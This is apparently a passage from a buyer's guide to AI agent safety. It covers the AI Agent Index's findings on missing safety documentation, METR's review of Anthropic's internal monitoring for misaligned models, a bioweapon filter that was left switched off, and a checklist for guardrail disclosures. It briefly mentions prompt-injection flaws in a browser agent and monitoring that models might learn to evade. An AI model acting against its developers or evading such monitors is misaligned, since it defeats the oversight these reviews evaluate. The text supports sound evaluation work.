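Staufer and colleagues, from universities in Britain and the United States and the research group Concordia AI, surveyed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents, chosen from 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to act with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own, and require no software engineering from the user. The final list has 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for business workflows.

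For the AI Agent Index, seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each of 30 agents, and a second person reviewed every entry. They disagreed on 37 of the 1,350 entries, which they settled by discussion. They used only public information, with a cut-off date of 31 December 2025. They opened accounts and explored demos where they could, but ran no tests. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries. According to the index's *Further Details* page, 23% responded, but only 4 of the 30 gave substantive comments.

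Eight of the fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing, risk evaluation, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, bug bounties and known incidents. Of the 240 entries in these fields, 135 (56%) had no public information. Overall, the researchers found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries. If they counted gaps the same way in both totals, about 8% of the entries outside the safety fields were blank.

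Business platforms had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety entries blank, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. If the kettle shop didn't build its own agent, it would probably buy a business platform.

Descriptions of features were much more common than results:

| What the public documentation included | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Some description of guardrails | 21 |
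| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A bug bounty or a way to report security flaws | 18 |
| Detailed records of the agent's actions | 10 |
| Sandboxing | 9 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |

Nine agents had no documented guardrails, and 25 had no published results from internal safety tests. Only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

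A buyer may learn little even from a filled-in entry. HubSpot's platform for building business agents uses PurpleLlama, a set of protective tools from Meta, and the firm PacketLabs tested whether outsiders could break into it. Staufer and colleagues found no method or results for either. Like most of the business platforms, HubSpot also holds certificates for data security and privacy. These can assure the shop that HubSpot handles its data properly, but they don't include a guardrail's recall or false positive rate.

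Customers of platforms like HubSpot's share responsibility for safety because the developer can't foresee every use, though customers have no way to inspect the underlying model. HubSpot requires human approval for actions by default, but an agent that starts automatically can run without it. If the shop set its agent to start whenever a complaint arrived, it might unintentionally remove the approval step.

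### Why "none found" does not mean "none exists"

The Index uses "None found" when the researchers found no public information and "None" when they confirmed that something was absent. The nine agents without documented guardrails may therefore still have them. A company may test its agent regularly but publish nothing about it, describe its checks only to paying customers, or publish in a language other than English or Mandarin, the two that the researchers covered.

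Other gaps arose because the researchers' rules for filling in the fields counted only features of the agent, not safety tests of the underlying model. Most of the 30 agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and may gain some protection from those companies' work on the model.

A blank under "known incidents" could mean that an agent has had no incidents. Only eight agents had known incidents or reported security concerns, so up to 22 of the 135 gaps might come from that field. Excluding it hardly changes the overall result, because at least 113 of the remaining 210 entries (54%) would still be blank.

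A documented guardrail may not work well, and the researchers did not test any. Perplexity, which makes the browser agent Comet, has published research on defending against prompt injection, but security researchers found several prompt-injection weaknesses in Comet in 2025. In one case, the agent could carry out commands hidden in a web page.

The list of incidents also does not rank agents by safety. It includes Claude Code, the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, but not Kimi OK Computer, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which had information in only one. Popular, well-documented products probably attract more security researchers, who then find more flaws.

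The Index is strong evidence of what a buyer could learn from public documents at the end of 2025, but weak evidence of how safe the agents were. It is also a year old, and because it leaves out ordinary development toolkits, it has no entries for Amazon or NVIDIA. Whatever the reason for missing documentation, the shop can't plan around a guardrail without knowing what it checks.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

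The Index drew only on public documents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, saw some of Anthropic's private information and afterward had a lower opinion of the company's monitoring.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers several ways its models might cause catastrophic harm. In the section "Misalignment in high-stakes settings", Anthropic argues that the risk from models acting against their developers' intentions is low. An appendix describes how the company monitors its internal use of its models, in more detail than most operators publish. It covers reviews after the fact, tests of those reviews, classifiers that can block an action, and the monitoring's important limitations.

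Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic is right about the risk as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

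The internal version contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The finding probably concerns the internal monitoring described in the appendix, so it provides little evidence about the guardrails in products that Anthropic sells. Other people can't judge how much weaker the monitoring is because Anthropic hasn't published the examples.

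This complicates the lesson from the Index, because a company may have good safeguards that it hasn't published anything about, or may leave out its worst results even when it publishes a great deal. Readers of the public report could not have known that the missing examples would lower their opinion of the monitoring.

#### How much weight the review can bear

Jurkovic and colleagues call their outside review relatively lightweight, and they relied solely on the internal report. They did not run Anthropic's monitors, plant violations or measure recall, so the review provides no error rate.

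Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions while it reviewed the draft. They made minor changes in response to its comments, mostly to wording and clarity. Anthropic allowed a review this critical to appear, which is some evidence that it did not use the veto to protect its reputation here. The veto could still keep a harsher review from the public, and outsiders might never learn that such a review existed.

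#### Anthropic's position

Anthropic does not seem to have published a direct reply to the review. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) came out five days before the review and gives the company's general reasons for withholding information, which are that some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

The first reason is plausible for monitoring. A detailed example of something a monitor missed could teach an attacker, or a future model trained on the text, how to avoid it. But the same example would embarrass the company, and a reader can't tell which concern led the company to withhold it. An independent reviewer with full access can help settle such doubts.

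Anthropic says it has begun to give a METR team "employee-like access", and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also wants evaluators to be independent, including by holding no shares in the companies they evaluate. Jurkovic and colleagues began their work before this arrangement and did not have such access. Later reviewers with it could test the monitoring directly, which would provide much stronger evidence than another reading of the report.

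#### A filter that was switched off

The same risk report also discloses that, for 11 months, classifiers meant to catch requests for help with biological weapons were not running on contractors' exchanges with Anthropic's models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). No accuracy test would have revealed this failure.

However high their recall, those classifiers could not flag anything in the 133 million exchanges they were never run on. Most of those exchanges were presumably harmless, so the number doesn't measure harm. A shop could make the same mistake on a smaller scale by adding a guardrail to its website chat and forgetting the version of the agent that its staff use.

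Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing how much of its traffic a guardrail covers, which few companies do. Buyers need that figure as much as an error rate. If violations are spread evenly across traffic, a check with 90% recall that runs on half of the traffic catches 45% of them.

### What a usable guardrail document would contain

The kettle shop could send the following list to any vendor. Some items are already public, but they are spread across guides, papers and outside reviews, and no vendor in the comparison table has every item public for any single check. "None found" means the same here as in the Index.

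| Item | Published so far |
|---|---|
| Which content the check reads, and which it skips | OpenAI, AWS and Microsoft, for the points where their checks run |
| Default settings, with the version they apply to | OpenAI and AWS publish defaults, often without a version and on several pages |
| What happens after a violation | OpenAI and AWS |
| What happens when the check breaks or times out | OpenAI, for breakage; API7 and WSO2, for gateways that call Bedrock |
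| Recall and false positive rate at the same threshold | NVIDIA, for old models; OpenAI publishes precision at set levels of recall for its hallucination check |
| Test data, including its size and the share of violations | NVIDIA; OpenAI, for its hallucination check |
| The model behind the check and the date of the test | NVIDIA publishes both; OpenAI names the models |
| Response times, including the slowest cases | OpenAI, for its hallucination check |
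| Error rates for several checks working together | None found from the six vendors; Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven layers |
| Share of real traffic that the check covers | Anthropic, for one gap in its bioweapon classifiers |
| Results from live use, including an estimate of missed violations | Anthropic has published results for sessions it had already flagged; no estimate of misses found |
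| An outside review, with the reviewer's access and the vendor's right of veto | METR, for one section of Anthropic's risk report |
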